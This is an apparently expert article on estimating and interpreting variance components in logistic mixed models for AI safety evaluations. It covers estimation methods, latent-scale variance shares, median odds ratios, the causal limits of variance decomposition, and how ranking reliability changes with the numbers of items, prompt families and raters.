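Benedetti, Platt and Atherton (2014), in *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data*, simulated 424 scenarios with one grouping factor and 250 data sets each. The median error in the estimated variance was 48% for penalized quasi-likelihood and 29% for adaptive quadrature, which approximates the integral more accurately. These errors ignore direction, so they include chance scatter as well as bias. The bias is easier to see in the scenarios with two observations per group, where increasing the data from 150 to 1,500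 observations reduced the error from 52% to 16% for quadrature but left it above 70% for penalized quasi-likelihood.

Bellio and colleagues explain that more data may not help penalized quasi-likelihood, because even with a single random effect its estimates approach the true values only if both the number of levels and the number of observations per level keep growing. Ali, Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size issues in multilevel logistic regression models*, found that maximum likelihood did better than penalized quasi-likelihood and needed smaller samples. There is little reason to choose penalized quasi-likelihood for a safety evaluation of ordinary size.

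### The Laplace approximation in lme4

The `glmer` function in lme4 uses the Laplace approximation by default. For each candidate set of variances, it finds the random effects at which the expression inside the integral is highest. It then treats the logarithm of that expression as an upside-down parabola around the peak, which makes the integral easy to solve:

L ≈ (2π)^(D/2) × (height of the peak) × det(H)^(−1/2)

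D is the number of random effects, and the matrix H describes how sharply the logarithm curves at the peak. The inputs are again the table and the formula. The output includes a standard error for the intercept but none for the variances, as Grilli and Innocenti (2016) point out in *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects*.

The parabola fits badly when a level has few judgements. If an item's judgements are all passes, for example, they rule out high failure probabilities but hardly distinguish between low ones, so the curve is lopsided.

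Statisticians often test these methods on a salamander breeding experiment in which 60 males and 60 females each met six partners, and each pair either mated or did not. Males and females are crossed, like AI models and items. Christoffersen, Clements and colleagues (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Mixed Models with Probit Link Functions*, fitted these data with a probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression. The Laplace approximation gave standard deviations of 0.626 for females and 0.576 for males, while a more accurate method that estimates the integral by random sampling gave 0.710 and 0.681. The Laplace variances (the squared standard deviations) were therefore 22% and 28% lower. The fixed effects hardly differed, so they would not have alerted an analyst to the problem.

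The invented evaluation has 600 judgements per AI model and 36 per item, but only three for each combination of AI model and item. The AI model × item variance is therefore the one that `glmer` is most likely to underestimate. In simulations by Bellio and colleagues, the Laplace estimates had a substantial bias in one demanding setting, and it shrank only slowly as the data grew to 100,000 observations. In some other settings, the Laplace estimates were about as accurate as those of a better method.

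### Adaptive quadrature

Adaptive quadrature evaluates the expression inside the integral at several points around the peak and takes a weighted sum. The Laplace approximation is adaptive quadrature with one point. The analyst chooses the number of points, and a few are usually enough. Bellio and colleagues found that one point gave standard deviations that were clearly too low, even in large data sets, while five points removed the bias and gave almost the same results as 25. *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* (2023) reports that confidence intervals from the Laplace approximation very often missed the true value in a difficult simulation, and that using many more points reduced the problem.

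The number of evaluations multiplies with each random effect that the software has to integrate jointly. Christoffersen and colleagues timed the calculation for one group of 16 observations at 0.09 milliseconds with two random effects and 342 milliseconds with seven. The salamander data split into six blocks with 20 random effects each, so using five points per effect would require 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, evaluations per block. Christoffersen and colleagues did not attempt this. In lme4, using more than one point is possible only when the formula has a single random-effects term.

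Bellio and colleagues avoid this for two crossed factors by fitting simpler regressions that omit one or both factors. These regressions need only one-dimensional integrals, and formulas convert their results into estimates for the crossed model. But the formulas apply to probit regression with two main effects, and a safety evaluation usually also needs interactions and a rater term.

### Bayesian sampling

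Bayesian software such as brms treats the variances and all the random effects as unknowns. Instead of calculating the integral, it draws thousands of combinations of their values, in proportion to how well each combination fits both the data and the priors. Ignoring the random effects in those draws is equivalent to integrating them out. The user supplies the table, the formula and the priors, and the draws give an interval for every component and for any quantity calculated from several components.

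The main drawbacks are that sampling is slow and that users must check whether the sampler has worked. Christoffersen and colleagues needed 770 seconds for a Bayesian fit of the salamander data, compared with 0.3 seconds for the Laplace approximation. Hardy and colleagues needed about five and a half hours for their 29,923 agent results. They ran six chains, which are separate sequences of draws with different starting points, and kept 3,750 draws in total. If the chains settle in different places, or move so slowly that successive draws are nearly identical, the intervals are unreliable.

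### Components with few levels

The number of levels limits how well any method can estimate a variance. Suppose that the evaluators could observe the random effects directly, without having to infer them from passes and failures. The estimated variance of *n* normal effects would still have a relative standard error of √(2/(*n* − 1)), and the chi-squared distribution gives the exact 95% interval:

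| Levels | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters | 100% | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 10 prompt families | 47% | 0.47 to 3.33 |
| 12 AI models | 43% | 0.50 to 2.88 |
| 54 AI models | 19% | 0.71 to 1.52 |
| 200 items | 10% | 0.83 to 1.23 |

With three raters, an estimated rater variance of 0.36 has an interval from 0.10 to 14. The upper limit is so high because three raters can easily have similar standards by chance, even if standards vary widely among raters in general. If the true variance were at the lower limit, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average would fail 6% of responses, compared with 4.7% for an average rater. At the upper limit, the stricter rater would fail 68%. An evaluator with three raters can therefore estimate how those three differ but learns very little about how much raters vary in general.

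More judgements from the same raters barely improve the estimate of rater variance. When Benedetti and colleagues simulated data with only six groups, increasing the number of observations from 150 to 1,500 lowered the median error of the quadrature estimates from 53% to 48%. With 1,500 observations in 75 groups, the median error was 16%.

Real intervals are wider than those in the table because pass/fail outcomes measure the effects only roughly. Hardy and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.78 for their 54 AI models, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.07. Observing the effects directly would have narrowed that interval to about 0.66 to 0.96. The interval for their 13 scaffolds was 0.06 to 1.74, which direct observation would have narrowed to about 0.57 to 1.30. The 1,117 tasks had a standard deviation of 2.41, with an interval of only 2.25 to 2.58.

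Maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate variances when a factor has few levels. Even if the effects of the *n* levels were observed directly, it would divide the sum of squared deviations by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which would give an unbiased estimate. The result would average a third too low for three raters and 8% too low for 12 AI models. In lme4, the standard correction is available only for linear mixed models, so `glmer` estimates have this bias in addition to any from the Laplace approximation.

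Luettgau and colleagues recommend Bayesian mixed models for small evaluations because of partial pooling. This is a good reason to use them when there are many small groups, but partial pooling doesn't help when there are few groups. The amount of pooling depends on the variance between groups, and three raters provide almost no information about that variance.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Software often reports that a variance component is exactly zero, and lme4 also warns of a "singular fit". This happens when the levels differ by no more than chance alone would produce. Suppose three raters each judge 50 different responses and the average failure rate is 15%. Chance gives each rater's observed log-odds a variance of about 1/(50 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.16. A simple estimate of the rater variance is the variance of the three observed log-odds minus 0.16. Since a variance cannot be negative,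 the estimate is zero whenever the observed variance is below 0.16.

By this calculation, an evaluation with three equally strict raters would give a rater variance estimate of zero about 63% of the time. If the true rater variance were 0.36, the estimate would still be zero about 26% of the time, so a zero is only weak evidence that the raters are equally strict.

Grilli and Innocenti measured how often variance estimates are zero in crossed logistic models. They simulated two crossed factors with ten levels each and fitted 500 data sets per scenario with lme4. The table shows the percentage of zero estimates for each factor when both have the same true variance.

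| Observations per combination | True variance 0.25 | True variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% and 25% | 47% and 54% |
| 5 | 3% and 2% | 47% and 42% |
| 10 | 1% and 0% | 45% and 36% |
| 20 | 0% and 0% | 34% and 24% |

More observations solved the problem for the variance of 0.25. The variance of 0.01 required more levels. With ten observations per combination, zeros fell to 20% and 12% with 20 levels per factor and disappeared with 50. A component that small would rarely matter in practice, so the larger concern for evaluators is the top row, where lme4 missed a substantial variance in about a quarter of data sets.

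Dropping a term because its estimate is zero means assuming that the component does not exist, even though this is uncertain. Keeping the term and reporting the upper end of its interval is safer.

### The influence of the prior

Bayesian estimates are never exactly zero, but they depend on the prior when a factor has few levels. For every standard deviation, Hardy and colleagues used the brms default, the same half-*t* prior as *Quality Without Usefulness*. This prior puts half of its probability on standard deviations above 1.9, which is large for raters. If the standard deviation were 1.9, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average would fail 25% of responses where the average rater fails 4.7%.

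Suppose the evaluators observe the strictness of three raters directly and find a standard deviation of 0.6. With the half-*t* prior, the posterior median is 0.94 and the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 3.8. A tighter prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives a median of 0.57 and an interval from 0.31 to 1.1. The evaluators would reach quite different conclusions from the same data about how much a new rater could change the results. If they had observed 54 raters with the same spread, the two medians would differ by only about 0.01.

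The tighter prior is reasonable if earlier evaluations with similar instructions found modest differences between raters. Without such evidence, the wide interval better reflects what we can learn from three raters.

A prior that is meant to be informative can also produce variance estimates that are far too large. Grilli and Innocenti tried two priors with a fast Bayesian approximation. When the true variances were 0.25 and there was one observation per combination, 4% to 5% of estimates exceeded 2 with one prior and 11% did with the other, which they had considered more informative. They left out data sets with such estimates when calculating average bias, so their generally favourable results for the Bayesian method depend on an analyst noticing these estimates and changing the prior.

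A standard deviation cannot be negative, so its posterior interval always lies above zero. The lower limit of 0.06 for scaffolds in the study by Hardy and colleagues is therefore not evidence that scaffolds differ.

### Rare failures

A pass/fail judgement provides the most information about log-odds when the two outcomes are equally likely. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. This product is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%, so a hundred judgements at a failure rate of 1% provide about as much information as four at 50%.

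When failures are rare, it is hard to tell how much items differ. An item that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% of the time are 2.3 apart in log-odds, about one and a half standard deviations of the item effects in the invented evaluation. If 12 equally safe AI models answer each item once, the first item will produce no failures 89% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The two items will usually have identical results, so the estimate of the item variance depends on the few items with failures and on the assumption that the item effects are normally distributed.

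In the simulations of Benedetti and colleagues, an outcome rate of 5% raised the median error in the variance to 56% for quadrature and 62% for penalized quasi-likelihood. At that rate, quadrature also failed to converge in 32% of data sets on average, meaning that it gave a warning or did not settle on an estimate. Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier (2007), in *A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models*, advise having more than one expected event per group. Each AI model × item combination in the invented evaluation has three judgements. At the average failure rate of 16%, that gives about 0.5 expected failures, which is below the recommended level.

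These studies do not cover the hardest case, rare outcomes with crossed factors. Benedetti and colleagues simulated rare outcomes with only one grouping factor, and Grilli and Innocenti simulated crossed factors with outcomes that were far from rare. An evaluator who expects few failures can simulate tables with the planned numbers of AI models, items and raters, and check whether the chosen method recovers the variances used to create them.

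### What to report

An analyst should report every variance component, including any estimated at zero, with an interval and the number of levels it was estimated from. The usual interval of two standard errors either side is a poor choice, because the uncertainty is lopsided and Moineddin and colleagues found that the standard errors of variance components were too small. With lme4, an analyst can use a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new tables from the fitted model, refits the model to each and uses the spread of the estimates. But if the original estimate is zero, the simulated tables will contain no variation from that source, and the interval will be too narrow. In that case, a Bayesian fit is more informative, as is a profile likelihood, which shows how much worse the model fits as the variance moves away from its best value.

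For a Bayesian fit, the report should state the priors and show how the results change under a tighter and a wider prior for each component with few levels. It should also give the standard convergence checks, some of which are built into Luettgau and colleagues' HiBayES software. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the sampler's correlated draws. For their main model, Hardy and colleagues report R-hat values of 1.00 and effective sample sizes of at least 1,559 for the variance components. They also report no divergent transitions, which are numerical failures that can leave part of the distribution unexplored.

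A report should also include the fits that failed. Moineddin and colleagues found that with 30 groups of five observations and a small true variance, only 56% of fits converged. Among those that converged, the estimated spread of the group intercepts was on average 174% too high. Some of that excess probably comes from selection, because fits tended to fail when the data showed little variation between groups. An evaluator who keeps changing the formula until the software stops giving warnings risks the same kind of selection.

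Agreement between estimation methods provides only limited reassurance. Hardy and colleagues compared five estimators on their agent data, and such a comparison can reveal results that depend on one method. But Benedetti and colleagues could not find a general rule for how closely two methods must agree before an analyst can trust them. With six groups and 1,500 observations, the median error was 48% for quadrature and 43% for penalized quasi-likelihood, so two similar estimates could both be far from the true value.

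## Turning variance components into shares of a single outcome

An item variance of 2.25 is larger than a rater variance of 0.36, but expressing either as a share of the variation in pass/fail judgements requires a total. That total must include the variation that remains when all the effects are known. A linear mixed model estimates this residual variance from the data, but a logistic mixed model does not. An outcome with failure probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is on the probability scale and so cannot be added to the item and rater variances, which are in log-odds.

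### The latent residual

The usual solution is to treat each pass or fail as the visible result of a hidden continuous score. *Variance partitioning in multilevel models for count data* (2019) gives the example of an exam, where a continuous mark lies behind each pass or fail. In a safety evaluation, the hidden score would be how unsafe a response seems to a rater at the moment of judging. It is the sum of the log-odds η from the equation and random noise ε:

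*z* = η + ε, with a failure whenever *z* > 0

Suppose ε follows the standard logistic distribution, with density e^ε/(1 + e^ε)². The probability that *z* exceeds zero is then 1/(1 + e^(−η)), the same failure probability as in logistic regression. Because the two descriptions make identical predictions, we cannot tell from pass/fail data whether the hidden score exists.

The variance of the noise follows from the density alone:

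∫ ε² e^ε/(1 + e^ε)² dε = 4 × (1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + …) = 4 × π²/12 = π²/3 ≈ 3.29

The latent residual is the variance of the noise in the hidden scores. The data cannot determine its size, because doubling every hidden score, noise included, would leave each score on the same side of zero and change no outcome. Logistic regression therefore fixes it at 3.29 in every evaluation, and probit regression fixes it at 1, which sets the unit of measurement. If AI models and raters behaved more consistently, the latent residual in a logistic model would stay at 3.29 and the other components would grow.

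Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002), in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, find the hidden score reasonable when a pass mark divides a continuous scale, but harder to justify for truly discrete outcomes such as deaths or votes. Safety evaluations include both kinds. Medical advice can be more or less dangerous, so a rater who decides whether it is dangerous enough to fail is applying a cut-off. Whether an agent deleted a user's files is closer to a discrete outcome. Hardy and colleagues use the hidden-score form for all their agent tasks, and for tasks with discrete outcomes the resulting shares are mainly a convention.

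### Variance shares and correlations

A variance share is one component divided by the sum of all the components and the latent residual. In the invented evaluation of 12 AI models, the components add up to 5.74, and adding the latent residual of 3.29 gives a total of 9.03.

| Term | Variance | Variance share | Median odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.64 | 7.1% | 2.1 |
| Prompt family | 1.00 | 11.1% | 2.6 |
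| Item within family | 2.25 | 24.9% | 4.2 |
| AI model × family | 0.49 | 5.4% | 1.9 |
| AI model × item | 1.00 | 11.1% | 2.6 |
| Rater | 0.36 | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Latent residual | 3.29 | 36.4% | – |

The 7.1% share for AI models applies to a single judgement. Averaging over 200 items removes much of the other variation, so the evaluation can still rank AI models well.

The 36.4% for the latent residual includes any rater × AI model × item effect as well as pure chance.

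Many analysts report an intraclass correlation, the correlation between the hidden scores of two judgements that share something. If they share only an AI model, the correlation is 0.64/9.03, or 7.1%, the same as the AI models' share of the variance. Two judgements of the same item, with different AI models and raters, also share a prompt family, so their correlation is 3.25/9.03, or 36%. Two raters' judgements of the same response have a correlation of 5.38/9.03, or 60%. A report that gives "the intraclass correlation for items" should therefore state which components are in the numerator.

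### The median odds ratio

The median odds ratio describes a variance component without using the latent residual. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* credits it to Larsen and Merlo. When the same AI model answers two randomly chosen items and the same rater judges both answers, the higher odds of failing can be divided by the lower. The median odds ratio for items is the median of this ratio over all possible pairs of items.

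The formula follows from the normal distribution. The difference between two independent effects with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Half of all normal draws lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so the median size of the difference is 0.6745 × √2 × σ = 0.954σ. Converting from log-odds to odds gives

median odds ratio = exp(0.954σ)

With σ = 1.5, the ratio for items is 4.2, which is about how much two items differ if one fails 2.4% of the time and the other 9.2%. The ratio for AI models is 2.1, which is about the difference between failure rates of 3.3% and 6.8%.

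*Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects*, a guide for anaesthesia researchers, explains the measure as how much a patient's odds increase when they move from a lower-risk hospital to a higher-risk one. For an evaluator, the equivalent is replacing a lenient rater with a stricter one, which multiplies the odds of failing by 1.8 in the median case.

The median odds ratio depends on only one variance component, so adding a set of much more varied items would leave the raters' ratio at 1.8 but reduce their share of the variance. The ratio is only as certain as the variance used to calculate it. With three raters, even the best-case interval for that variance, 0.10 to 14, gives median odds ratios from about 1.3 to about 36.

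### From log-odds to failure rates

Readers usually want failure rates, which the intercept alone does not give. The intercept of −3 corresponds to a failure rate of 4.7%. This is well below the average over all AI models, items and raters, because a positive deviation raises a low rate more than an equal negative deviation lowers it.

The average has no exact formula in logistic regression. An approximation that Scott Zeger and two colleagues published in 1988 shrinks the intercept towards zero before converting it:

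average log-odds ≈ β₀ / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here σ² is the sum of all the components, 5.74. The square root in the approximation is 1.73, so the shrunken intercept is −1.74, which corresponds to a failure rate of 15.0%. Calculating the average numerically gives 15.6%. In *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) compare this approximation with two others. They find one of the others more accurate, but note that simulation is more accurate than all three.

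Both rates are useful if the report labels them. The rate for a typical case is 4.7%, while the expected rate across the whole evaluation is 15.6%. A company that quoted 4.7% as its products' failure rate would understate it by a factor of three.

### Shares on the probability scale

The table gives each term's share of the variance in hidden scores. An analyst may instead want each term's share of the variance in the actual zeros and ones. Goldstein and colleagues offer several ways to calculate this.

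Their linearisation replaces the curve that connects log-odds to probability with a straight line. Near a failure probability *p*, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so a variance of σ² in log-odds becomes σ²*p*²(1 − *p*)² in probability. With one source of variation, the share is

σ²*p*²(1 − *p*)² / [σ²*p*²(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = σ² / [σ² + 1/(*p*(1 − *p*))]

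The right-hand side has the same form as the latent share, with 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) in place of 3.29. Nakagawa and colleagues derive the same residual differently. The two methods can still give different results, because Goldstein and colleagues calculate *p* with the random effects set to zero, whereas Nakagawa and colleagues advise correcting the intercept to get an average probability.

Simulation avoids the straight line. The analyst draws many random effects from the fitted distributions, converts each sum to a probability and compares the variance of those probabilities with the average of *p*(1 − *p*). For a single term such as AI models, the analyst averages the probabilities over all the other effects before calculating the variance. Applied to the invented evaluation, the methods give these shares:

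| Method | Residual | AI model | Item | All six terms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent residual | 3.29 | 7.1% | 24.9% | 63.6% |
| Linearisation at *p* = 4.7% | 22.1 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Linearisation at *p* = 15.6% | 7.6 | 4.8% | 16.9% | 43.1% |
| Simulation | – | 3.2% | 12.4% | 39.4% |

Simulation works best on the probability scale because its only approximation comes from using a finite number of draws. Linearising at 4.7% gives about half the simulated value for all six terms together. Linearising at the average rate gets closer but overstates the shares of AI models and items. Both linearisations are poor here because the variances are large and the curve bends sharply over that range. When Goldstein and colleagues analysed whether 800 British respondents preferred to vote Conservative in 1983, the variance between groups was only 0.142, and linearisation and simulation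 both gave a share of 3.4%, compared with a latent share of 4.1%.

The six terms' individual simulated shares add up to about 30%, but together the terms account for 39%. The remaining 9 points come from combinations of effects, because a strict rater raises the failure rate of a hard item by more percentage points than that of an easy one. This interaction exists only on the probability scale, since the effects add up exactly in log-odds.

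Shares on the probability scale also depend heavily on the base rate. Suppose one AI model fails 40% of judgements and another fails 20%. The variance between them is 0.01, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the share is 4.8%. If the rates are 2% and 1%, one AI model still fails twice as often as the other, but the share is only 0.2%. When failures are rare, the variance of one outcome is roughly proportional to the failure rate, while the variance between AI models is proportional to the square of that rate.

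The same thing happens in the invented evaluation when only the intercept changes. AI models account for 4.7% of the variance in outcomes when the average failure rate is 50%, 3.2% when it is 15.6%, and 1.0% when it is 2.3%, although their share of the latent variance stays at 7.1%.

*Variance partitioning in multilevel logistic models that exhibit overdispersion* (Browne, Subramanian and colleagues, 2005) found this pattern in Indian census data on illiteracy. The study divided people into 12 types by sex, social group and urban or rural residence. The share of variance due to differences between districts, calculated by linearisation, was 5.4% for the type with 15% illiteracy and 9.8% for a type with 50%. The latent share was 11.5% for all 12 types.

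When the analyst uses linearisation, the latent share is always larger, because 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) is never below 4. One sentence in the article by Nakagawa and colleagues states the reverse, but their worked example agrees with the algebra. In simulated data on beetle colour, differences between populations had a share of 22.6% with the latent residual and 19.5% with the alternative.

The latent share is better for comparing evaluations with different failure rates. On the probability scale, AI models would seem to converge as a safety benchmark became easier, even if the differences in their log-odds stayed the same. The probability-scale share is appropriate for measuring how well the terms predict individual passes and failures in one evaluation, and a report that uses it should also give the average failure rate.

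### Why adding a term rescales the others

Adding a useful term to a linear mixed model lowers the residual variance. In a logistic mixed model, the latent residual variance is fixed, so the other estimates grow instead. The new term explains some of what was previously noise, which makes the same real differences larger relative to the noise that remains.

Suppose an analyst fits two AI models as fixed effects and, with all the other terms included, finds a difference of 0.8 in log-odds. On an average item with an average rater, this could mean failure rates of 4.7% and 10.0%, an odds ratio of 2.2. An ordinary logistic regression without the random effects would estimate the difference as about 0.8/√(1 + 0.346 × 5.10) = 0.48, where 5.10 is the variance of the omitted terms. The average failure rates would be about 14% and 21%, an odds ratio of 1.6. Both estimates are valid, but the larger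 one compares the AI models under the same conditions, while the smaller one compares their averages over all conditions.

Variance components rescale in the same way. In Nakagawa and colleagues' beetle example, adding diet and habitat to the equation raised the variance between populations from 1.002 to 1.111 and the variance between containers from 0.136 to 0.186. They do not describe these increases as rescaling. The two predictors had a variance of 0.220 in log-odds, so by the formula the other variances should rise by about 8%. This would explain most of the increase for populations but only a fifth of it for containers, where the estimate was small and probably imprecise.

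Variance shares are more stable because the rescaling affects the numerator and most of the denominator. If each response has only one rater and the analyst leaves out the AI model × item term, the AI model variance falls from 0.64 to about 0.48, but the AI model share only falls from 7.1% to 7.0%. The median odds ratio has no denominator, and it falls from 2.1 to 1.9. Evaluators who compare median odds ratios from two studies should check that both used the same terms.

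Adding a term can also change what an existing share means. When Browne and colleagues first fitted the illiteracy data without a term for states, districts had a latent share of 7.6%. After they added the term, states had a share of 8.9% and the share for districts fell to 0.8%, so most of the apparent variation between districts had been variation between states. Similarly, an evaluator who left prompt families out of the equation would attribute their variance to items.

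### What "comes from the AI model" can mean

Someone who sees a latent share of 7.1% may say that 7% of the variation in safety comes from the AI model. A reader could easily conclude from this that developers have little influence over safety and that the prompts matter much more.

But the share depends on which AI models the evaluators chose, even if the effect of safety training stays the same. If they tested 12 similar releases from one developer, the standard deviation between AI models might be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the share would fall to 1.9%. If they included several AI models with no safety training, the standard deviation might be 2 and the share 32%.

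The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case against such readings in a 1974 article, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006). He was writing about heritability, the share of variance in a trait that genetic differences account for. He argued that a small component can mean either that a cause has little effect or that it hardly varied in the population studied, and that the analysis cannot show which. He therefore called the analysis "local". A trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

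Lewontin also argued that dividing a single event between its causes makes no sense when the causes interact. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. An unsafe response likewise needs both an AI model and a prompt, so it would be meaningless to attribute 7% of a particular failure to the AI model.

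Interactions cause trouble for populations too. Take two invented AI models, C and D, with these log-odds of failing:

| | Role-play | Direct request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| D | −1 | −5 | −3 |

The four values have a variance of 2. Prompt families account for half of it and the interaction for the other half. AI models account for none, because C and D have the same average. Yet the variance would disappear if users switched entirely to C and double to 4 if they switched entirely to D. This is Lewontin's point that removing a source of variation can increase the total.

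The interaction in this example can't be assigned to the AI models or the prompts alone, because "D is weak against role-play" and "role-play is dangerous for D" describe the same fact. In the larger evaluation, the two interactions have a combined share of 16.5%. Counting them with the AI models would raise the models' share to 23.6%, while counting them with the prompts would raise the prompts' share from 36.0% to 52.5%. Listing the interactions separately avoids this arbitrary choice.

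Lewontin concluded that geneticists should end "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees that the estimates depend on the population but disagrees that this makes them useless. A population quantity can be informative as long as readers recognise that it describes a population.

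In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Lu and Bourrat (2022) identify a causal claim that a variance share can support. If causes have additive effects and vary independently, a cause's share equals the proportion of variance that would disappear if everyone had the same value of it. In their example of plants with two genotypes, heritability is 60%, and giving every plant the same genotype, whichever it is, would reduce the variance in height by 60%. When they introduce an interaction, heritability is 50.3%, but the reduction is 66.4% with one genotype and 34.2% with the other.

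The average of those two reductions is again 50.3%. For C and D, a fall of 100% and a rise of 100% likewise average to zero, which is the AI models' share. For the invented evaluation, 7.1% is the average reduction in latent variance from replacing all 12 AI models with copies of one of them. This is a real causal quantity, but a developer would seldom need it, because the reduction from adopting one particular AI model could be quite different.

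The independence condition is easier to meet in AI evaluation than in genetics, because evaluators can make the two causes independent by having every AI model answer every item. Red teams break this independence when they adapt their prompts to each AI model's weaknesses. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether a high failure rate reflects a weak AI model or a more determined attack.

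Even with a perfect design, a share of variance is a poor guide to lowering the failure rate. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farm where fertiliser accounts for 97% of the explained variation in plant height and breed for only 3%. One affordable change in fertiliser would add 3 units to the average height, while an affordable change in breed would add 5. The farmer should buy the new breed, because the decision depends on how much each available change would raise the average height, not on the variance among the existing plants.

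Similarly, suppose a safety developer finds a new training method that lowers every AI model's log-odds of failing by 1. The average failure rate drops from 15.6% to 9.0%, but every variance component and latent share stays the same. The developer could not have inferred from the item share of 24.9% that training the AI models could achieve this.

Browne and colleagues recommend targeting states with low literacy instead of individual districts, because states vary more. This is a sensible way to find where the problem is concentrated, but it is weaker evidence about what would work, since a national programme could help every state equally without changing the variance between them. Similarly, a large variance component for prompt families is a good reason to examine the worst families, but it cannot show whether changing the AI model's training or blocking the prompts would prevent more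 failures.

Lewontin proposed measuring the norm of reaction instead, a table of how each genotype turns out in each environment. He noted that this is impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. But evaluators of AI models can routinely run the same model on every prompt family before and after a change in training, and the difference in results directly estimates what the change achieved on those prompts.

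## From single outcomes to average scores, rankings and safety thresholds

In the invented evaluation, AI models account for only 7.1% of the latent variance in a single judgement, but evaluators rank the models by each one's average over 600 judgements, three for each of 200 items.

### How averaging shrinks each error

The average of *n* independent effects with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/*n*. C's average hidden score contains ten family effects, 200 item effects, three rater effects and 600 draws of noise, so each kind of error shrinks by a different factor. C's own deviation doesn't shrink, because it is the same in every judgement.

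| Term | Variance in one judgement | Averaged over | Variance in the average | Can change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.64 | 1 | 0.6400 | (signal) |
| AI model × family | 0.49 | 10 | 0.0490 | yes |
| AI model × item | 1.00 | 200 | 0.0050 | yes |
| Latent residual | 3.29 | 600 | 0.0055 | yes |
| Prompt family | 1.00 | 10 | 0.1000 | no |
| Item within family | 2.25 | 200 | 0.0113 | no |
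| Rater | 0.36 | 3 | 0.1200 | no |

Averaging reduces the latent residual from the largest term in a single judgement to almost the smallest. Rater variance, which is minor in a single judgement, becomes the largest source of error in the average because there are only three raters.

The last column holds only if every AI model answered the same items and was graded by the same raters. A strict panel then raises C's and D's averages equally, so the shift cancels when we subtract one from the other. The effects of hard items and hard families cancel too. The interactions and the noise differ between C and D, so they remain in the difference.

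Ranking reliability counts only the errors that remain. With *F* families, *I* items in total and *R* raters, it is

ranking reliability = σ²(AI model) / [σ²(AI model) + σ²(AI model × family)/*F* + σ²(AI model × item)/*I* + σ²(rater × AI model)/*R* + 3.29/(*I* × *R*)]

The rater × AI model variance is zero in the example, so the errors add up to 0.0595 and the result is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.0595) = 0.91

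Absolute reliability adds the errors that move every AI model's score together, which are σ²(family)/*F*, σ²(item)/*I*, σ²(rater)/*R* and σ²(rater × item)/(*I* × *R*). These come to 0.2313, so

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.0595 + 0.2313) = 0.69

Absolute reliability cannot exceed ranking reliability, because it has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large. For a single judgement, absolute reliability is 0.64/9.03, the same 7.1% as the variance share. The small share and the reliable ranking therefore come from the same calculation with different numbers of items and raters.

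A ranking reliability of 0.91 means that if the evaluators repeated the evaluation with new families, items and raters, the two sets of average scores should correlate at about 0.91. The evaluation would rank two randomly chosen AI models in the wrong order about 9% of the time.

Many individual comparisons between AI models are still uncertain. The difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0595), or 0.34, so an observed difference must exceed about 0.68 in log-odds to be significant at the usual 5% level. With a standard deviation of 0.8 between AI models, 45% of pairs have a true difference smaller than 0.68.

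### Projections for other designs

The same formulas give the expected reliability of an evaluation that nobody has run yet. In the table, the variance components stay the same and only the design changes. In the rows with 12 raters, each response still gets three judgements, but each rater judges every AI model's answers to a quarter of the items.

| Design | Judgements per AI model | Ranking reliability | Absolute reliability |
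|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 1 rater | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 200 items in 10 families, 1 rater | 200 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 200 items in 10 families, 3 raters | 600 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited items in 10 families, 3 raters | unlimited | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 200 items in 20 families, 3 raters | 600 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 200 items in 10 families, 12 raters | 600 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 200 items in 20 families, 12 raters | 600 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

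Adding unlimited items from the same families would raise ranking reliability only from 0.91 to 0.93, because 0.049 of the 0.0595 error variance comes from AI models doing unusually well or badly on particular families. More role-play prompts measure C's weakness on role-play more precisely, but not its weaknesses on families outside the test. Spreading the same 200 items over 20 families halves the 0.049.

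Hardy and colleagues prove the general version for agent benchmarks. With a fixed total number of tasks, spreading them over more benchmarks improves the ranking whenever AI models have benchmark-specific strengths. The proof assumes that a new benchmark is as informative as the old ones and takes no extra resources to set up. Prompt families may need few extra resources, but an evaluator who has to invent ten more could end up with near-copies of the first ten, and these would add much less information.

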